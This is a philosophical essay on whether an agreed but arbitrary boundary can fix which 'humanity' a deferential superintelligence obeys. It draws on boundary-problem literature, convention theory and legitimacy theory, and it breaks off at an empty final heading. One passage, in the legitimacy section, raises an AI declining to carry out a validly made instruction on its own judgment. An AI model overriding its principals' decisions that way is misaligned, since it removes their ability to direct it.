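# Can an arbitrary but agreed boundary settle which humanity a superintelligence defers to?

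## Why an AI that defers to humanity needs a list of who counts

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking and could act on the whole world. People who plan for such a system disagree about whose wishes it should serve. Some propose that it defer to humanity. People would form a collective instruction by voting, deliberating or some other method, and the AI would treat that instruction as settling what it does, within whatever limits its designers gave it. This appeals because no company or government would get to choose everyone else's future. But before humanity can instruct the AI, someone has to decide who belongs to humanity for this purpose. Those whose views go into the instruction are its constituency, which democratic theorists also call the "demos". States face the same difficulty, known as the boundary problem, and theorists still disagree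 about how to solve it after half a century of work.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) states the deferential view clearly. It holds that the "will of humanity" is the proper target for systems that affect the future of all humans, such as the United Nations and perhaps an artificial superintelligence. Its argument is that if humanity should choose its own future, it should also choose what its most powerful systems pursue, and any other target risks suppressing that choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes and criticises a more mechanical version, in which a single powerful AI infers the preferences of all humans, uses them to estimate a social welfare function (a rule for ranking outcomes for society as a whole) and optimises that function. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a related proposal that a superintelligence do what existing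 humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought longer.

Developers have already tried public participation on a smaller scale. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment with principles from the public, and an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams across twelve countries to explore ways to gather public input. The paper describes the aim as moving control from a small group of developers to "a representative public". A sample can only be representative of a particular population, so someone has to name that population first. The paper also discusses the security problem of Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. Checking that every participant is genuine likewise requires a rule about who may participate.

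*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that an approach of this kind may be democratic in name only, depending on the procedure that turns people's input into constraints on the AI. The list of participants is part of that procedure. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has examined the list most directly, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He divides the design of any AI that follows society's views into decisions about standing (whose views go in), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers cannot leave standing for the AI to figure out, because it would have to ask some group of people who ought to count, and the answer may depend on whom it asks. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote of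 men.

### The regress

Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, wrote in 1956, "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost entirely neglected this problem, and Frederick Whelan named it the boundary problem in a 1983 essay. Whelan argued that a group needs a list of voters before it can settle anything by vote. If people dispute the list and the group votes to resolve the dispute, it needs a list for that vote too. The same is true of any earlier vote, so some list must exist before the first one.

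An invented example shows how this could matter for an AI. Suppose a hundred people match the world's age distribution, so that about a quarter, on Baum's figure, are under fifteen. The seventy-five older people favour some irreversible instruction by 42 to 33, and the twenty-five younger ones oppose it by 20 to 5. The instruction passes if only the older people vote, but fails by 53 to 47 if all hundred do. Now suppose they first vote on whether the young may take part, and everyone backs the list that gives the result they want. The older electorate keeps the young out by 42 to 33, while the full electorate lets them in by 53 to 47. Each electorate votes to keep its own membership, and another round of voting would give the same results.

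The regress need not end with everybody included. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2018) points out that nothing makes the group grow from one step to the next, and in the example above the older electorate never grows. Arrhenius also gives a real case, which Whelan had discussed before, about who should vote on a settlement for Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the British government represented the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either of those boundaries gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and more democracy would not have settled their disagreement.

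Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, set out the regress as two claims. The first is that a decision is democratic only if people also chose its rules democratically, including the rule about who votes, and chose the rules for that choice democratically, and so on without end. The second is that nobody can hold an infinite series of votes. Together the claims make every democratic decision impossible, so at least one has to be rejected, and they reject the first. In their example, a monarch decrees a fair procedure just before an unavoidable resignation and hands power to the people. The people deliberate, each with an equal chance to argue a case, and then vote unanimously. Their decision looks democratic even though no vote set its rules, and even if they would have voted the rules down.

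That reply seems right, and it helps the designers of a deferential AI, who would otherwise have to meet an impossible condition. But the example persuades because the monarch's procedure gave everyone a fair part. If the decree had enfranchised only dukes, the example would not persuade anyone, even if the dukes all agreed. So the first list doesn't need a vote behind it, but it still needs some other defence. Whelan thought that democratic theory contains no such defence and that democracy is practicable only where an acceptable boundary already exists for historical reasons. The political theorist Sarah Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, answers that this treats democracy as only a procedure, when it is also a set of values, equality above all, and those values may help determine who belongs.

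### Those affected and those subjected

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) names two principles as the main solutions in the literature. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. When Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many complained that people who commuted in from the suburbs should have had a vote too. The all-subjected principle holds that everyone whom a decision binds or coerces should have a say. A foreigner who has lived in a country for years has to obey its laws, often without a vote in its national elections. Song observes that principles of this kind would give long-term residents the vote and take it away from citizens abroad whom the state no longer coerces.

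In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, the Oxford political theorist David Miller (2020) argues against the all-affected principle with the example of job applicants. They may have a great deal at stake in the appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand fair consideration, but not a share in the decision. Arrhenius, who defends the principle, replies that "a say" can mean a vote, a veto, or only the right to put one's case, depending on how the decision affects the person. Dahl and Whelan also objected that the principle would require a new electorate for every decision. The reply is that the principle is an ideal for judging practical arrangements, much as a utilitarian may judge ordinary rules of thumb by their effect on welfare. These replies let the principle survive the objections, but it does not produce a list of voters until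 someone works out which effects matter and what kind of say each one justifies, which Arrhenius admits has not yet been done.

The all-subjected principle looks more restrictive, and its supporters have hoped that it would keep the franchise roughly as it is. Whether it does depends on what counts as subjection. Swedish law binds Arrhenius to wear a seat belt in cars even if Arrhenius never gets into one, because a violation would bring prosecution. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it would be liable. Miller answers that such hypothetical threats are irrelevant, and that subjection justifies a vote when it actually shapes a person's life, opening some options and closing others, because that is when the person risks domination. Miller also finds the principle too narrow in some cases. For example, a residents' association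 that plants trees and repaints buildings coerces nobody, but the residents should surely still be able to take part.

The two principles give more similar answers for a superintelligence than for a state. An AI that can act on the whole world could affect or compel anyone, so neither principle gives a reason to leave out a living person for being foreign or far away. They are less help in deciding whether to count children and people not yet born. Dahl's later formula for the subjected refers to "all adults", an age limit that subjection does not explain, since the law binds children too. People not yet born cannot obey or disobey anything today, but an irreversible instruction could still fix the conditions of their whole lives.

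### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller thinks the search for a single principle was a mistake, because a political boundary involves three variables and the usual principles deal with only one of them. Domain is where and to whom decisions apply, constituency is who may take part in making them, and scope is which issues the body may decide. (Dahl used "domain" for the set of people who make up the unit.) Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection in the city but not about health services, and Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic in that. Ideally, a body of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for an area that only they inhabit.

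Where the three do not match, a reformer can change any of them. If a state makes laws against what foreigners do in their own countries, one remedy is to give the foreigners a vote. Miller prefers that the state stop making such laws, except where self-defence requires them, and rely on agreements with other states. His remedy changes the domain but not the constituency.

| Variable | Oxford City Council | A superintelligence that defers to humanity |
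|---|---|---|
| Domain | The city | The world |
| Scope | Local matters such as rubbish collection | Possibly everything, unless its designers set limits |
| Constituency | The people of Oxford, through their councillors | Open |

Designers have less room to adjust the entries in the right-hand column. They might narrow the scope, for instance by forbidding the AI to alter human bodies whatever the instruction says. But whoever writes such a limit decides something for the whole world, and people can question their right to do so, just as they can with the list. The domain is even harder to shrink, because a system able to act everywhere affects everyone even by leaving some region alone. So while a state can adjust all three variables, the AI's designers must rely mostly on how they define the constituency.

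### The candidates

Writers on AI usually say "humanity" or "society" and stop there. Baum collects many of the beings that the words might or might not cover, and with a few additions the possible constituencies are these:

- Citizens of existing states. Governments already keep the registers. A world list made from them would omit stateless people and would take over every state's own rules about who is a citizen.
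- Living adults. This carries the ordinary franchise over to the planet. Age stands in for political competence, and it is open to dispute which age is right; a line at eighteen would leave out well over a quarter of the people alive.
- All living humans. Infants would need somebody to speak for them. Baum also asks about serial killers and others whom many would want to exclude. To exclude them, designers would need a definition of the antisocial, and definitions of madness have changed a great deal over the centuries.
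- Living humans together with future people. The Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, so the unborn could vastly outnumber the living. No survey can reach them. Living proxies would have to state their views, and which future people ever exist may depend on the instruction.
- A list that includes the dead, who left wishes behind them and whose projects an instruction could undo, though it can no longer coerce them.
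- A list that includes animals. If an AI learns its values from humans alone, Baum warns, it may carry on the abuse of livestock. But a cow cannot fill in a questionnaire, and a human who interprets its behaviour has to make large assumptions.
- A list that includes digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, allow that some of them might be sentient, or have other grounds for claiming moral or political status.

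Digital minds pose a problem that no electorate has yet faced. Software is easy to copy, so a constituency that admitted AIs on equal terms could soon consist mostly of AIs, and whoever made the copies might control the result. Baum doubts that this would justify excluding AIs, and compares excluding them to the white minority's disenfranchisement of the black majority in South Africa. Animals and infants face the opposite risk, that they would be included but have too little influence. Miller observes that admitting a group does not ensure that the outcome moves in its favour, since a majority may carry on as before or even harden its position. How much a group gains from being included depends on how the views are then combined.

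None of these candidates is absurd, and several have serious arguments behind them, but the arguments support different lists. A vote among the candidates' supporters would itself need a list of who may vote. States in a similar position have mostly settled for a conventional boundary, one that holds because people expect each other to accept it, even though a different boundary could have worked. Their laws still commonly have legitimacy, which makes it right to act on a decision even for people who think it mistaken. May the makers of a superintelligence likewise fix one of these constituencies by agreement, without proving it the right one? If they did, would the instruction it gave have legitimacy both for the people on the list and for those left out?

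## What makes a boundary arbitrary, and when people accept one anyway

If the makers of a superintelligence fixed by agreement which people it defers to, critics would call the choice arbitrary. They would be right in the sense that another choice could have served. But "arbitrary" covers at least four different complaints. People reasonably accept boundaries despite some of these complaints, and are right to reject them over others.

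### Four complaints about a line

Most countries let people vote at eighteen, and a few at sixteen or seventeen. There are good reasons to have an age limit and not to set it at five or forty, but nobody can show that eighteen is right and seventeen wrong. A limit is underdetermined when, as here, the reasons narrow it to a range and someone has to pick a point inside it. Seventeen-year-olds may fairly ask why they have to wait, but if the limit moved to seventeen, sixteen-year-olds could ask the same thing.

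Most national borders are arbitrary because they result from accidents, such as where an army stopped or which neighbouring king a princess married. Miller accepts that the shapes of existing states are "somewhat arbitrary", but thinks they can still be good places for democracy if the people inside them can now live together as political equals. Some theorists say that moving a border only replaces one accident with another. Miller disagrees, because new boundaries have sometimes produced working democracies where the old ones enclosed people who struggled to govern themselves together.

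A rule that lets only men, or only white people, vote is discriminatory because it depends on a trait that has no bearing on whether someone should have a vote. Defenders of an age limit can say that the line has to fall somewhere, but that argument doesn't justify limiting the vote to men, because a state doesn't need to draw a line between the sexes at all.

A boundary may also be rigged, meaning drawn to get a particular result. Politicians do this when they gerrymander electoral districts, often with oddly shaped lines, but a rigged line can look harmless. Suppose a governing party lowers the voting age to seventeen because its polls show that seventeen-year-olds support it. Seventeen is as defensible as eighteen, so the party could reasonably choose either, and it chose the one that helped it. To recognize that the boundary is rigged, one has to know why the party chose it.

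Someone who accepts the voting age and the border between France and Belgium has accepted only that when people need a line and no option is clearly better than the rest, any reasonable one will do. That principle doesn't support restricting the vote by race, because nobody needs that line. It doesn't support a rigged line either, because the people who drew it exploited everyone else's need for a settlement.

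People can often object to a real boundary on several grounds. A list of the world's registered citizens would be accidental in most places, but discriminatory wherever a state had refused citizenship to an ethnic minority, as Myanmar did to most Rohingya. Victorious armies usually draw borders in their own favour, so many borders that now look accidental began as rigged. If people accept those borders today, they must do so for some reason other than a fair origin.

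### How an arbitrary line comes to hold

In *Of the objects of allegiance*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people accept a government mostly because it has held power for a long time. On his account, almost every government began in usurpation or rebellion, and only long possession led people to regard its power as a right. People need order, so they obey some government, and habit determines which one. A kingdom needs a settled rule for who inherits the crown, but any settled rule would meet that need. Where no government has held power for long, Hume accepts present possession instead, since few governments could justify their power if people looked closely at how it began.

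Hume explains property similarly in *Of the rules, which determine property*. Strangers founding a society would need to know who owned what. They could not give each thing to the person best suited to it, because they would quarrel endlessly about who that was. The obvious course is to let everyone keep what they already hold. Hume confines this rule to the founding, because if people followed it for ever, nobody would have to return stolen goods and it would reward every injustice. Long possession has a similar limit, though Hume does not draw it in these terms. The age of a boundary can explain why people put up with it without showing that they should, as the long exclusion of women from the vote illustrates.

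Custom is also slow. Hume thought a century barely enough to remove people's scruples about a new government. A superintelligence's constituency would be new, and the AI might carry out an irreversible instruction long before anyone had got used to that constituency. Something other than habit would have to lead people to accept it in time.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that people can often converge on the same choice without shared history or communication. He asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone who had the same instructions, if neither could contact the other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Each of these choices is a focal point, an option that stands out and that each person can expect the others to notice.

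In another of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each send troops to occupy a line on a map. Each wants as much land as possible, but they will avoid a battle only if their lines match. Fourteen of the 22 people who played one commander drew the line along the river, as did 14 of the 23 who played the other. Almost all the rest drew lines that differed from one another. A single road might have worked as well, but the map had several, and a commander who picked one could not know which the enemy would pick.

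Focal points can work even when they favour one side. Schelling had pairs of players choose heads or tails, with a prize only if they matched. Heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, while tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 players who stood to get less from heads, 15 chose it anyway, and most of their partners did too. Schelling says such outcomes are not particularly fair. The players accept them because each would do worse by choosing something the other does not expect.

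The philosopher David Lewis built on Hume and Schelling in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. His examples include drivers on a two-lane road, who hardly care whether they keep left or right so long as everyone does the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and wants all to conform provided that nearly all do. There must also be another regularity that could have worked the same way. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

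Hume's account thus requires a shared interest in having some settlement, Schelling's requires a salient option (one that stands out), and Lewis's requires people to expect one another to conform. Humanity might well share that interest if the AI would otherwise have no instruction or take one from a single company. Salience is more doubtful. "Everyone alive" stands out in much the way the river does, since any age limit raises the question of which age, and the case for coherent extrapolated volition draws on this. But "all living adults" stands out too, because nearly every state gives adults the vote. Lewis observes that when options stand out in different ways, people will converge only if they weigh those ways similarly.

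Precedent can fail for the same reason. In Lewis's example, you and I are cut off during a call that I made, and I call back. The next day we are cut off during a call that you made. Following the precedent could mean that I call back again, or that you do because you made the original call. The history of voting is similarly ambiguous. States have always excluded young children, but they have also repeatedly given the vote to people they once excluded. Lewis's conventions also concern recurring situations, in which people can learn from earlier cases what to expect, while humanity would give an irreversible instruction only once.

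### Coordination, or a fight over the spoils

Lewis restricts coordination problems to situations in which "coincidence of interest predominates". He means that the differences between what people get from any one outcome are small compared with some of the differences between outcomes. The rule of the road meets this condition, because everyone gains from driving on the same side and nobody gains much more than anyone else. The choice of a constituency may not. In the earlier example of a hundred people, the result depended only on the list. A second invented example, with figures for the whole world, shows how hard compromise would be.

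Suppose 5.7 billion adults and 2.5 billion children must choose between two irreversible instructions, A and B. The adults favour A by 53% to 47%. If children count as well, proxies speak for them and favour B by 60% to 40%.

| Who counts | For A | For B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 3.021 billion | 2.679 billion | A wins by 342 million |
| Adults, and children through proxies | 4.021 billion | 4.179 billion | B wins by 158 million |

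Both lists are defensible, and whoever chooses between them determines the winner. The adult list doesn't require guessing what infants want, while the full list includes the children, who will probably live with the result longest.

A compromise on how to count children would still give the whole outcome to either A or B. If each child counted for half a vote, A would win by 92 million, and B would need each child to count for more than about two-thirds of a vote. Designers might instead count everyone above some lower age. Suppose there are equally many children of every age and the proxies split in the same way for each. Lowering the limit from eighteen to seventeen would then cut A's lead from 342 million to 314 million, and A would still win, as one would hope when the exact line is underdetermined. But if the limit were six, A would win by about 9 million, and if it were five, B would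 win by about 19 million. It is hard to think of a reason for preferring six to five that is strong enough to justify deciding the outcome.

Whether supporters of A and B could still settle on a list depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose each side values its own list at 10 and a deadlock at 0, and they deadlock whenever they back different lists. If each side values the other's list at 8, they resemble two friends who prefer different restaurants but would much rather eat together than apart. Holding out then makes sense only if the other side is more than 44 per cent likely to give way. If each values the other's list at only 1, holding out makes sense whenever that likelihood is above 9 per cent. If the other's list is worth less than a deadlock, conceding never makes sense, and neither list can become a convention.

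That last case also weakens Lewis's explanation of why people feel bound by conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against both their own preferences and other people's. But someone who prefers deadlock to B does not act against their own preferences by rejecting the list that produces B.

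A convention can sometimes settle even a fight over spoils. The economist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, imagines two people who both want an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that person gets it and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. Once both expect a particular person to be the owner, the other does best to stand back. But with these numbers, standing back is the better choice only for someone more than 99 per cent sure that the rival will claim. If neither has any such expectation, each claims 99 per cent of the time in Myerson's model, so they nearly always fight and on average gain nothing. A larger prize therefore makes an agreed owner more valuable but harder to sustain.

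A coin toss is fair for friends who disagree about restaurants, and it works better than each choosing at random because they always end up in the same place. But in the invented example everyone knows how the votes would fall, so a toss between the lists would be a toss between A and B, and it would ignore what 8.2 billion people thought. Myerson also points out that whoever loses a toss may want another, so the parties also need to agree on whose decision is final. The power to make that decision can be profitable, and a developer that announced the constituency of its own AI would hold that power.

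So choosing a constituency can be a coordination problem or a fight over who benefits, depending largely on what people know when they choose. If they settle the list before anyone has proposed A or B, most of them cannot tell which list will help them, and they have good reason to want some sensible list in place. Once they can predict the result, they have reason to fight over the list as hard as they would over the result. But some could predict a good deal from the start. Nearly half of Niger's population is under fifteen, compared with about one in nine people in Japan, so both governments would already know which list gave their country more weight.

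### Conditions for living with an arbitrary line

Four conditions help explain why people ordinarily tolerate a boundary that is underdetermined or accidental. Few boundaries fully meet all four, but meeting one well may make up for doing badly on another. For instance, people may tolerate a border that was unfairly created by conquest if it now does them little harm and they are free to campaign for a different one.

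1. The cost of the line is bounded. A seventeen-year-old who misses an election can vote in the next one. People on the list also need some protection against losing too much. Miller argues that in a stable electorate that takes many decisions, each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not, unless the same majority wins every time.
2. The line has an even-handed origin. Hume wanted the rules of property to be "inflexible either by spite or favour", and whoever draws a boundary should likewise not choose it for the result. A salient line can still fail this condition, because negotiators can arrange matters so that the outcome they want looks like the obvious one. Schelling mentions the formula for contributions to UNRRA, a United Nations relief agency of the 1940s. It was a flat 1 per cent of gross national product, the roundest number available, and it was also the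 formula that the United States preferred.
3. Those left out have some remedy. They may be able to go to court, protest, move to another country or seek its protection, although a superintelligence could put some of these out of reach. Hume, for all his respect for long possession, allowed resistance to tyranny. He thought it absurd to grant people a share in power and deny them the right to defend it.
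4. People can revise the line. States that once excluded women later admitted them, and some federations have redrawn their internal boundaries. A line that people can correct needs less justification at the start, as long as no decision taken under it has already closed the question for good.

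## What legitimacy means for an instruction given to a superintelligence

People can tolerate a boundary and still doubt that the group inside it has the right to tell them what to do. A seventeen-year-old may not mind the voting age much but still ask why laws made by older people's representatives should bind seventeen-year-olds. The usual answer is that the laws are legitimate. That can mean that citizens should obey them, that the police may enforce them on people who had no vote, such as children and tourists, or that officials should carry them out even when they disagree. In a working state these three mostly hold together, so people seldom need to say which they mean, but for a superintelligence one can hold without the others.

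Suppose the constituency is all living adults, and they vote by 53 to 47 per cent to ban anyone from ever settling another planet. An adult on the losing side has to decide whether to accept the ban. A twelve-year-old, who had no vote, can ask why the AI may enforce it on children too. The AI's designers have to decide whether it should treat the vote as settling what it does or only as evidence of what people want. These are questions about acceptance, imposition and deference, and answering one may leave the others open.

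### Authority without a vote, legitimacy without obedience

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve its subjects by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls this the most influential theory of legitimate authority and sets out three conditions:

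- Normal justification: people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they followed the authority than if they did not.
- Independence: the matter is one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- Dependence: the authority bases its commands on an attempt to weigh those same reasons.

When an authority meets these conditions, its commands give people a reason to obey and also a reason not to act on the considerations against obeying. For example, a patient who trusts a good doctor takes the prescribed dose rather than averaging it with their own guess.

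None of the conditions requires a vote. Kirby explains that consent plays only a small part in the theory and can at most legitimise a regime that otherwise just falls short. So on Raz's account, the ban's authority over a person would not depend on whether that person was among the voters. The twelve-year-old might have to accept it and an adult who voted might not, depending on whose reasons it served. If the adults had thought only of themselves, they would fail the dependence condition towards children, even if the ban happened to suit children. Many people would also say that individuals should decide for themselves where to live. If they are right, the ban would fail the independence condition however wise it was.

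Raz adds that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority. Kirby doubts that this requirement is consistent with Raz's other views. Raz needs it to show that people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgement, but it conflicts with his view that governments may promote good ways of life among citizens who misunderstand what is good. If the requirement is correct, it would be hard to meet for an irreversible instruction, because people judge authorities such as doctors and governments partly on their record, and a constituency that gives only one instruction has no record.

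Raz wrote about people, but his test can also be applied to an AI. A superintelligence would usually know more than the voters about what a ban on settling planets would do, so it would lack the ordinary reason for following an authority, which is that the authority is more likely to be right. Its designers might still want it to defer because they cannot be sure its judgement is as good as it seems. The independence condition suggests another reason, since on some matters it may be better for people to decide than for someone else to find them the right answer. That would justify deference even to voters who were likely to choose badly, but only on those matters.

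According to a summary of Raz's article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, the most common moderate criticism of his theory is that political authority also needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership of a community. If this criticism is right, the list matters after all, because people left off it may have no such bond with those who gave the instruction.

Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, separates legitimacy from the duty to obey. On the traditional view, as *Farewell to Political Obligation* describes it, a legitimate state can create a moral duty to obey its laws, largely regardless of their content. Applbaum (2010) argues in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey* that legitimacy could instead be a moral power that makes people liable without necessarily giving them a duty. People are liable in this sense when someone else's decision can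 change their moral position. For instance, when a landlord sells a building, the tenants get a new landlord whether or not they agreed. Applbaum thinks this view makes better sense of justified civil disobedience, in which people break an unjust law while recognising that it is legitimate.

Mikalsen (2024), in *Political Legitimacy*, objects that nobody can say what legitimacy morally requires without looking at the argument that justifies the right to rule, and that Applbaum's own argument favours a duty to obey. Applbaum (2024), in *Legitimacy Revisited*, agrees that the argument ordinarily does, but wants a concept of legitimacy that people with other moral theories can also use. Mikalsen explains civil disobedience by treating the duty to obey as presumptive, so that stronger reasons can defeat it. The two accounts have much the same implication for the outvoted adult, who can regard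 the ban as valid and still have good reason to refuse to help with it.

But a superintelligence may not need anyone's help. A state depends on millions of people to pay taxes, staff offices and turn up for jury service, and if enough of them refuse, a law fails. An AI that can act on the whole world could stop everyone from leaving Earth by itself. Refusing to cooperate would then achieve very little, so whether the AI may impose the ban matters more than whether anyone has a duty to obey it. Applbaum also distinguishes a successful use of moral power from a justified use of causal power. An AI built on that distinction could treat a cruel instruction as validly made and still decline to carry it out. Its designers would then have to specify when it should decline and justify that limit.

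### What a vote adds to a correct answer

By 2020 philosophers of AI had adapted John Rawls's political liberalism to argue for a vote on an AI's principles, even if the AI knows more than the voters and its designers would prefer to ask it, or a panel of ethicists, what it ought to do. People who reason carefully still disagree about how to live, so even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it. Building a powerful AI to follow that theory would impose it on people who reject it. A vote, unlike a proof, would mean that people had endorsed the principles they were to live under. These philosophers left open who should be represented in the vote.

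*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* examines that reply more closely. Being certain what an AI ought to do would be enough to justify building it to do that, but reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how to find it. The paper calls the missing justification a "justificatory gap". Democratic alignment tries to fill this gap by giving everyone affected a say.

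One defence of the democratic approach is that it produces better answers. People often know their own interests better than experts do, and large groups can judge well. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time in a group of 101 and about 99.9 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001. The paper points out that real voters rarely meet these assumptions, that experts could use the theorem too, and that it presupposes a correct answer.

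The theorem also doesn't help in choosing a constituency. In the earlier worldwide example, adults alone chose A, while adults and children together chose B. With billions of voters on each list, the theorem would imply that each result is almost certainly correct. They can't both be correct, so at least one list must violate the theorem's assumptions, but the designers can't use the theorem to work out which.

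The other defence is that democracy prevents wrongful coercion. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car with a built-in speed limit. The car doesn't order its passenger to go slower, but whoever chose the limit still restricts what the passenger can do. To defend democratic alignment this way, its supporters have to show that alignment can coerce people, that such coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not avoid it. The paper finds difficulties with all four claims.

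A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce customers who can easily switch to another assistant, so experts could avoid coercion by making sure that people always have several differently aligned AIs to choose from. With a single superintelligence, people would have no alternative, which strengthens the case for giving them a say. Experts might also justify their choice by a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and choosing the action that scores best overall. But people disagree about both the weights and the rule, so this seems to shift the disagreement to those questions more than settle it.

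Democratic alignment has a similar weakness. Any voting procedure relies on moral assumptions, for instance that votes should count equally, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. The paper calls this a bootstrapping problem, because the procedure needs the same justification it is supposed to supply. It also raises the concern that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide an AI. Designers would then have to add rules of their own, and coercion would return. It suggests combining expert judgement with public participation, at least for some uses.

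The choice of constituency is one of those assumptions. If having a say justifies coercing people who disagree, the vote helps to justify the ban to the adults who lost, because they had the same chance as anyone else to stop it. It does not justify the ban in that way to the twelve-year-old, who had no vote.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn this into a general argument against conventional constituencies:

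1. An instruction is legitimate only if the right group gave it.
2. A conventional boundary does not pick out the right group.
3. So an instruction from a group with a conventional boundary is not legitimate.

The second premise relies on the idea that people's expectations of one another make a boundary conventional. These expectations explain why people converge on a group, but they do not show that the group has any right to decide.

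The sceptic can support the first premise with *On the Demos and Its Kin* (Abizadeh, 2012). Democratic theory justifies power by the will of the people over whom rulers exercise it, so it needs an account of who those people are before it can establish whose will counts. A theocracy doesn't need such an account to defend its power, because it claims to rule by the will of a god. Asking the people to settle who they are would assume the answer, since someone must first decide whom to ask.

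Abizadeh argues that democratic theorists mistakenly assume that a people with definite limits exists before politics does. Democracy cannot draw those limits, so theorists tend to borrow them from the nation, meaning a group with a shared culture. But culture cannot fix the limits before politics either, which leaves ancestry, and few democrats would accept that as a ground for the vote. Abizadeh therefore rejects the assumption and argues that the demos is in principle unbounded, so rulers have to justify their power to everyone they subject to it. *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* (Rodin 2025) quotes the resulting rule, a version of the all-subjected principle in which coercion is enough to make someone subject, even without a legal obligation to comply.

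If Abizadeh is right, the adults' ban is illegitimate, because the AI would coerce children who had no say. But Abizadeh gives no reason to reject deference to humanity altogether, since a list of everyone the AI coerces would rest on a principle rather than a convention. Such a list would be difficult to draw up, because somebody would have to decide whether the AI coerces a newborn baby, or a piece of software that can be copied and deleted. People could also dispute who should make those decisions, which would raise the boundary problem again.

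A sceptic might go further and say that no constituency can ever be legitimate, because none can be chosen democratically. Some theorists accept this paradox because they think it helps them challenge common ideas about who may take part. *The Demos and Its Critics* (Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg, 2019) argues that it weakens their position instead. This is plausible, because if no list is legitimate, a list that includes only dukes is no less legitimate than a list of everyone alive, and people left off lose their strongest objection to being excluded.

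The argument also depends on an ambiguity in "the right group". If the phrase means the one correct group, the first premise makes every election ever held illegitimate, since no voting age is uniquely correct. If it means an acceptable group, the second premise is false for some conventional boundaries, such as a voting age of eighteen, so the argument no longer applies to all of them. It still applies to any list that leaves out someone with a strong claim to be on it, and people will disagree about whose claims are strong.

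### Legitimacy from within

Rodin rejects the first premise as Abizadeh understands it. The reply draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought politics must first secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. Williams held that a state which does this must also justify its power to each of its subjects, in terms that make sense to them in their time and place. Non-liberal states could therefore be legitimate in the past, but Williams thought their justifications of hierarchy no longer make sense to people in modern societies.

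Rodin adds a practical test, which is that a democracy must be able to make a decision without first having to settle who should make it. Rodin argues that Abizadeh's rule fails because it describes in principle who is subject to power but never produces a finished list. Rodin would define the demos as everyone who already has the right to vote, and would let it grow when its members come to think that someone else belongs. Until then, in Rodin's view, outsiders may have a complaint about justice, but the state does not owe them a justification of its power.

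Williams gives the example of the Spartans, who lived off the labour of the Helots, treated them as enemies and periodically hunted them. He thought nobody could give the Helots a reason not to revolt. Rodin infers that Sparta could still be legitimate for the Spartans, because it never claimed political authority over the Helots and was simply at war with them.

So the adults' ban might be legitimate for adults whatever it did to anyone else. That answers the question about acceptance but does not justify imposing the ban on others. Children, future people and perhaps digital minds would be in the Helots' position, except that they could not usefully revolt against a superintelligence. It would also be odd for the AI's designers to say that it was at war with these groups, and they would more likely say that it was acting rightly towards everyone. Williams defines a state's subjects as those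 in its power whom it thinks it may rightfully coerce, which would include the twelve-year-old. Rodin reaches the narrower result only by equating subjects with citizens.

The practical test also works less well here than in a state. Croatia can hold an election tomorrow because it already has a register of voters. Nobody yet has a right to vote on what a superintelligence does, so the designers can't take over an existing membership. They would have to create one, which is the decision that Rodin's reply was meant to make unnecessary. The test is still fair to apply to any proposal, because a principle that never produces a usable list can't give the AI an instruction, and some other person or group will then decide instead.

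### Legitimacy by comparison

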